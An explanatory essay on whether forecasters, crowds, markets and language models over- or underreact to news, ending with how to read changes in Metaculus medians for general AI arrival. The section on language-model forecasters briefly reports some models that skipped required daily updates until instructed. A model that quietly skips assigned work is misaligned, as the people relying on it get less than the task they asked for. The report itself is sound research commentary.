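Individual forecasters moved their forecasts 20 percent more than they should have. This seems to be partly a personal trait, because people who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made an above-average number of forecasts.

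Random errors in the forecasts also add movement. To explain the whole excess, these errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50 percent, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. I agree, but errors half as large would still explain about a quarter of the excess, because the effect depends on the square of the error.

A more serious problem is that overconfidence raises the ratio even if nobody reacts to news. Suppose someone forecasts 90 percent for events that happen 75 percent of the time, and never updates. Their average movement when the outcomes arrive is 0.21, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.09. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio rises to 1.32 when Augenblick and Rabin leave out the final jump to the outcome. But people may move too much because their first forecasts were too extreme.

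Excluding very small trades lowers the Betfair ratio to 1.01. Prices therefore come much closer to the Bayesian standard than individuals do, although forecasting sports matches is quite different from forecasting world politics.

Prices in other markets can be somewhat slow to reflect news. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied live basketball betting on the prediction market Kalshi and concludes that, even though everyone can see the score, prices may adjust gradually when traders have limited attention and face obstacles to trading. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices in political markets on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket are often too close to 50 percent, as averages of forecasts tend to be, but it doesn't track how prices respond to news.

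Kalshi traders can also be compared with professional forecasters. If professionals were slow to learn from inflation surprises, well-informed traders should expect higher inflation than the professionals after an unexpectedly high figure. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) found no such gap between Kalshi's average forecast for the next month and the median of a Reuters poll. Traders did give more weight to extreme outcomes. When the last figure was 0.1 points higher than expected, they raised their estimate of the chance of monthly inflation above 0.3 percent by about 4.7 points. However, traders can see the poll, so the two forecasts may agree because traders copy it.

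Prediction market traders also seem to have anticipated many revisions to official weather forecasts. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026), the official forecast moved toward the market price about four times as far as the price moved toward the forecast.

### Small, frequent updates

The best crowd forecasters update often and in small steps. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 Good Judgment forecasters who worked alone and couldn't see one another's forecasts. These forecasters averaged two forecasts per question and moved 20 percentage points per update, while superforecasters averaged about five forecasts and moved 11 points.

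Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's habits on half the questions and accuracy on the other half. The scores below are average squared errors on a scale from 0 to 2, where always saying 50 percent gives a score of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question.

| Size of updates | Infrequent updaters | Frequent updaters |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small | 0.394 | 0.292 |

Updating often and updating in small steps seem to reflect different strengths. Frequent updaters read more news, and their forecasts started out no better than other people's but improved more while a question was open. People who made small updates were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct.

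Simply telling forecasters to make smaller updates would be a mistake. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank everyone's updates by 30 percent in a simulation, the squared errors of final forecasts rose by about 4 percent. Enlarging the updates by 20 to 30 percent reduced the errors by 0.3 percent. About 65 percent of forecasters would have benefited from larger updates and 25 percent from smaller ones.

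This suggests slight underreaction, but the movement test in the same study showed too much movement. Forecasters who made large updates had by far the most excess movement, while those who made small updates were close to the Bayesian standard.

Both results can be true. A forecaster might give each of a group of events a 90 percent chance when only 60 percent of them will happen, and later lower each forecast to 70 percent. She should have cut her forecasts by 30 points instead of 20, so larger updates would have helped. But her average movement is 0.29, more than three times her initial uncertainty of 0.09. The movement test reflects the error in her first forecast, while the simulation measures only whether she corrected it enough. She would appear to underreact on the survey test, because she revised her forecasts down and the outcomes were, on average, lower still.

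Deadlines may also explain some of the underreaction. On nearly three-quarters of the questions, timing mattered and the event didn't happen. As in the die example, forecasters should keep lowering their probabilities on such questions as long as the event hasn't happened, and someone who updates only once can't do this well.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If this holds on crowd platforms, forecasters might overreact to daily headlines and underreact to decisive events.

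### Individuals and the crowd on the same platform

No published study seems to have estimated the error-on-revision coefficient for both individuals and their aggregate on the same crowd platform, so it is unknown whether the full survey pattern appears on such platforms.

The Good Judgment Project provides the closest substitute. Its individual forecasters moved too much, while extremizing, which pushes a forecast away from 50 percent, generally improved the averages of their forecasts. This resembles individual overreaction with consensus underreaction, and information scattered across forecasters would explain the contrast. However, extremizing corrects an average for being too close to 50 percent, not for moving too little after news. A forecaster can also move too much overall and still revise too little, as the 90 percent example shows.

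The result might not carry over to Metaculus, because its forecasters share more information and the median could overreact along with them. Hassoun and colleagues suggest overreaction as one possible reason for the exaggerated moves they saw there, but they chose those questions as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

Metaculus has the records needed for a proper test. For each question, researchers could compare forecasts on fixed dates and calculate revisions and errors for every user and for the median. They would also need to separate people who had updated their forecasts from people who had left old ones in place.

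### Language models that forecast real events

Many automated forecasters on these platforms use language models, and studies disagree about whether such models overreact or underreact. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 questions from Metaculus and two other forecasting sites, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts per question. One model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 stock index would not be above 6050 on a certain day in June 2025, but reversed its prediction when given news of "record highs." Another reversal followed headlines suggesting that US tariffs on China were likely to reach 150 percent, which didn't happen by the deadline.

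Karkar and Chopra call these errors recency bias and rumour overweighting. They found these errors by reading the models' answers and didn't report how often they occurred. The four models' average accuracy was 64 percent without news and 62 percent with it. News raised accuracy from 47 to 59 percent on finance questions but lowered it from 63 to 49 percent on entertainment questions. GPT-5, the newest of the four, improved slightly overall with news. With only 25 questions per category, some of these differences may be due to chance.

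In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired Metaculus questions with news to create 1,613 test cases and compared each model's revision with the change in the crowd's forecast. The models often revised their forecasts too little. Adding all the earlier news didn't fix this, and it made the larger models more likely to raise their forecasts when the crowd's forecast hadn't changed.

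This is weak evidence of underreaction. In the main test, a model saw one news item, while the crowd's revision reflected everything since the question opened. The models also answered on a ten-point scale, which can't register a change of two or three percentage points. The crowd may also have moved too far or not far enough. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the results about leading systems.

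Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, tested much stronger models over a longer period. They replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time, and the models could search it and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. The table shows how often GPT 5.5's most likely answer was correct in three versions of the test:

| How GPT 5.5 made its forecasts | Correct answers |
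|---|---|
| Revised day by day, with no new articles | 17.9% |
| Revised day by day, with new articles | 24.8% |
| Answered each question afresh one day before it resolved | 31.2% |

GPT 5.5 clearly benefited from the news, but it did better when it had no earlier forecast to revise. Part of the gap may come from attention, since it worked on one question at a time in the last version.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence that models stay too close to their initial forecasts. Goel and colleagues started every model with the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Most models improved these forecasts over the three months, but none improved them enough to match the score for making no forecasts, even though they had feedback showing that the inherited forecasts were scoring badly. The stronger models had beaten that score when they started from their own forecasts.

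In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models forecast on the first day and then skipped the remaining days without updating, much like the stale forecasts on human platforms, until Goel and colleagues added instructions encouraging them to revise. Models also sometimes treated their own old notes as established facts. But removing the notes made forecasts worse. Without a record of their earlier reasoning, models often revised their forecasts too much in response to weak evidence, much as Sung's model predicts for people with imperfect memory.

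Models can't yet reliably identify when others have overreacted, either. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) found that models given the day's news couldn't predict which stock-price moves would continue and which would reverse.

Averaging several copies of one model may not help much. When Goel and colleagues showed three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 their combined forecast, the copies moved toward it, even though the scoring rewarded useful disagreement, while copies working separately drifted apart. A platform that shows bots the current aggregate may therefore get many forecasts but little independent information. If the same rumour influences every copy's forecast, it will also influence the average.

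## Reading the median on an AI question

Metaculus' best-known AI question asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. The system must pass several tests, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold. In one test, it exchanges messages with judges for two hours while they try to work out whether it is human. The question opened in August 2020 and could stay open for decades, so readers have to judge its median without knowing the outcome.

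### The forecasts since 2020

In 2020, the median forecast was about 50 years away, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI. By February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030 from about 1,500 forecasters. The later figures in the table come from a related question page by Anthony (2020), a copy saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026, and the list of AI questions on Metaculus.

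| Date of reading | Median | 25 percent chance by | 75 percent chance by | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 | April 2038 | |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 | June 2045 | 38 months later |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | | | 9 months earlier |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 | October 2036 | 22 months earlier |

Two members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed their minds in a similar way. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for the arrival of general AI:

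| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Their forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

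The big change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028. The main reason given was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that estimated the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The latest Metaculus figure in the table predates that report.

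Expert panels offer less to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that answered a question about general AI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that happens, the median expected year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' overall median must be later than 2050 because it also includes the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Spreading the experts' probability evenly between 2050 and their 75 percent date of 2065 puts the overall median at about 2057.

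The panel has repeated only a broader question, about how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the average rose over nine months by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Testing whether one revision predicts the next requires a third round.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as its 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

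### What a run of moves in one direction shows

Repeated moves toward earlier dates may mean that forecasters are slow to react, but they may also reflect several surprises in a row. If each change is equally likely to go either way, there is a 1 in 16 chance that five in a row will all go the same way. People also tend to notice a forecast because it has been moving steadily, so the runs they hear about are a biased sample.

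Kokotajlo's and Lifland's individual forecast histories look somewhat sluggish. In 11 of the 14 pairs of successive changes to their medians for general AI up to January 2026, both changes went in the same direction. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of 11 or more such pairs would be about 3 percent. However, the two work together, so their forecasts aren't independent. Some of Kokotajlo's early medians were also reconstructed from other statements, and one is for a "point of no return" instead of general AI.

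Even if these forecasters were slow to react, extrapolating their changes would have been risky. The Metaculus median had long been falling, but after February 2025 it rose by three years. Kokotajlo moved his median to a later date four times between February 2025 and January 2026, but then moved his forecasts earlier.

The full Metaculus record could support a better test. Monthly readings from August 2020 to November 2026 would give about 75 changes. Regressing each change on the previous one would then give a coefficient with a standard error of about 0.12. The test could detect a coefficient of 0.5, similar to those for average growth forecasts, but would often miss one of 0.1 or 0.2. A few huge changes, such as those of 2022 and 2023, could also dominate the result.

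As with the survey panels, a positive coefficient wouldn't identify the cause of the lag, and forecasters could still share an overreaction they hadn't yet corrected even if the coefficient were zero.

### A median date can drift without any error

The median date for an event can also move later on average even when every forecaster is rational. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every day, and the average wait is ten years. The median wait is shorter, about 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 years, because a few very long waits raise the average.

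If the event doesn't happen today, tomorrow's situation is the same, so the median and mean dates both move one day later. There is about a 1 in 3,652 chance that it does happen today, in which case both dates jump back to today.

| | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|
| Change if the event doesn't happen today | +1 day | +1 day |
| Change if it happens today | −2,532 days | −3,652 days |
| Expected change, counting both | +0.31 days | 0 |

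The expected change in the median is 1 − 2,532/3,652, or about 0.31 days per day. The mean has no expected drift because its larger jump exactly offsets the daily delays. A rational forecaster's mean shouldn't move predictably, but the median can.

The size of the drift depends on the forecast. If the event is certain to happen within ten years and all dates are equally likely, the median is five years away. The median date moves only half a day later for each day without the event, and the small chance that the event happens that day cancels this out. The Metaculus forecast looks more like the first example. In mid-2026, its 75 percent date was about six years after the median, and its 25 percent date was less than three years before it.

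People who watch an open question see only the days on which the event didn't happen, so the drift they see is faster than 0.31 days per day. For example, an easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about a system that must solve school-level math problems and play a difficult video game, among other things. In December 2024, its median was December 2026. Ten months later, the median was October 2027. It had moved later by about one day per day, as it would if the daily chance had stayed the same and no news had arrived.

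Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the median on the harder question moved seven months later, but the remaining wait fell from about five years to a little over four. If the daily chance of arrival were constant, the median would have moved about 17 months later, so by that standard the crowd had become more optimistic about early arrival. Forecasters may have had other reasons for the move, but a later date isn't necessarily a more pessimistic forecast.

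### Why the outcome can't settle the matter yet

The error-on-revision test needs a forecast error, which nobody can calculate until general AI arrives. For example, the median moved 22 months earlier, to November 2030. If general AI arrives in June 2028, that revision was too small. If it arrives in June 2034, the revision was in the wrong direction.

Even after arrival, researchers would have only one outcome for the question's whole history. If it came earlier than all the medians, every move toward a later date would look like overreaction and every move toward an earlier one like underreaction. Researchers would need many questions with different outcomes to separate a general habit from one large surprise.

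Shorter-range AI questions do have outcomes, and forecasters have recently been too cautious on many of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives several examples:

- In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September 2026.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was $100 billion by July.
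- In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

These misses show that the forecasts were too low, but not that people reacted too little when they revised them. Todd's explanation is consistent with careful updating. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Many of the misses also have the same cause, faster progress than expected, so they aren't independent evidence of a bias.

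One example does include a revision, and it shows underreaction, though it is only one case. According to 80,000 Hours, AI researchers in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they changed this to 2025, but AI could do it by 2024 at the latest and perhaps already in 2023. They moved their forecast two years earlier and should have moved it three or four.

In an older and larger analysis by Metaculus, the crowd's average squared error on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. This shows some skill, but it doesn't measure whether the crowd's revisions were too large or too small. Metaculus warns that a good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

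### Public news, distant dates and absent forecasters

Much of the important news about AI, such as model releases, test scores and METR's report, is public and reaches most active forecasters at about the same time. As in the crowd example, public news reduces consensus underreaction and can make everyone overreact together. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed of progress at Anthropic was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If METR's central estimate is too high, averaging many forecasts based on it won't remove the error.

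The report's influence soon reached a general audience. Nine days after the AI Futures Project's update, Croxton (2026) wrote in the news story *‘I was seriously wrong’* that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. By then, a forecaster could have seen the same evidence several times and mistaken each appearance for an independent reason to update.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people overreacted to METR's report. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed its findings, but later pointed out that they concern only the automation of AI research. AI that excels at research might still need data from other fields before it could outperform experts at everything. Someone who already expected that obstacle has little reason to change their forecast because of the report.

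In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new forecasts moved in the right direction and that many people should have moved months earlier, but worries that some are now overreacting. The same person could make both mistakes, ignoring many small developments and then moving too far after one dramatic report.

Large revisions aren't always overreactions, though. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given AI less than a 4 percent chance of speeding up progress as much as METR's estimates imply. If those estimates are right, the model was badly wrong and the project had good reason to change its forecasts a lot.

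The long horizon also makes overreaction more likely. Average forecasts of economies two or more years ahead tend to overreact, and a date forecast can magnify a small mistake about the trend. Suppose general AI requires ten more doublings of some ability. If each doubling takes six months, general AI is five years away. If a few good months convince forecasters that each takes only four, they will forecast three years and four months instead. Mowshowitz warns that small changes in acceleration can change the date dramatically.

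Inattentive forecasters have the opposite effect. The question is due to close at the end of 2199, after about 179 years. By default, Metaculus lets a forecast stand for 10 percent of a question's lifetime, which here is almost 18 years, so many of the 1,900 forecasts may be old. But Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, and about 60 new ones from different people would have half of the total weight. The median could lag badly if only ten people respond to some news, or follow a small group of enthusiasts if 60 do.

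Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on the type of news and how long ago it came out. The median is more likely to lag behind the evidence after a series of small developments that prompts few updates, while shared overreaction is the greater risk a few weeks after a famous report that prompts hundreds. No study of AI-arrival forecasts has measured either effect well enough to justify a standard correction.

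### Correcting the consensus with its last revision

Survey research suggests a simple formula for anyone who wants to make a correction anyway:

corrected forecast = consensus + β × last revision

Here β is the consensus error-on-revision coefficient, so a positive β extends the last change and a negative one takes part of it back.

On the general AI question, the last revision in the table was −22 months, from September 2032 to November 2030. The corrected date depends heavily on where β comes from:

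| Source of β | β | Correction | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation, one year ahead | 1.23 | 27 months earlier | August 2028 |
| US nominal GDP, one year ahead | 0.56 | 12 months earlier | November 2029 |
| Economies of 89 countries, five years ahead | −0.10 | 2 months later | January 2031 |

The last row is simplified, because that study's regression also included the level of the previous forecast. But there is no good reason to prefer any of these coefficients for a question about AI. Even for the economic variables they describe, fixed corrections often made forecasts worse when researchers tested them on later data.

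The corrected date also depends on which earlier forecast the reader chooses. The revision is −31 months if measured from October 2025 instead of March 2026. With β at 0.56, the same current median then gives a corrected date of June 2029 instead of November 2029. The right coefficient also changes with the interval, as it did between one-month and three-month revisions of euro-area inflation forecasts.

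When the forecast is a date, the formula can also give a date in the past for an event that hasn't happened. Suppose dramatic news moves a median from five years away to one year away. With β at 0.56, the formula subtracts another 2.2 years, which puts the event more than a year ago. Part of a revision may also be the normal drift of a median, which contains no news to extrapolate.

The correction would have looked bad on this question in 2025. The median had moved later by 38 months, to June 2033, and the nominal GDP coefficient would have added another 21 months, to March 2035. By mid-2026, the median had moved earlier again, to November 2030. This doesn't prove that the correction was wrong, because the 2026 median isn't the true answer, but it shows that the formula can extend a move that forecasters soon reverse.

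Researchers could estimate the coefficient more safely from many resolved questions on the same platform, with similar horizons and fixed intervals between forecasts. To avoid impossible dates, they could use the probability of arrival by a fixed date instead of the median date. They would still need to test the correction on questions they hadn't used to estimate it.

### How to read a change in the median

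Without a reliable correction, a reader can still check what is behind a change:

1. Write down the dates of both readings, the medians and the 25 and 75 percent dates. If the median has moved later by no more than the time that has passed, the change may be ordinary drift.

2. Count how many different people have updated since the news and how old the other forecasts are. With 1,900 forecasts, ten updates are too few to show what the crowd thinks of the news.

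3. Compare the median of people who have updated recently with the median of everyone. If recent forecasters expect an earlier date, the full median may be lagging. But frequent updaters may have expected early arrival all along, so it is better to compare their new forecasts with their own old ones, if the data are available.

4. Ask whether the news was public. If everyone is responding to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. If people reached similar conclusions from different information, the average may not have moved far enough.

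5. Check whether the question's wording or rules have changed. The web address of the "weakly general" question still contains an older title, which asked about the first "artificial general intelligence system." A forecast made under one definition isn't directly comparable with one made under another.

6. Compare the median with other sources, but first make sure that they forecast the same event and report the same statistic. Manifold's copy of the general AI question shows an expected year of about 2036. That is a mean, so it could be later than the Metaculus median even if both crowds had identical beliefs. The expert panel's 2050 applies only if general AI arrives before 2100, and the panel uses a stricter economic definition. AI forecasting systems offer another comparison. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now match or beat top human forecasters on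 ordinary questions, but researchers still need to find out how well they do on less conventional ones.
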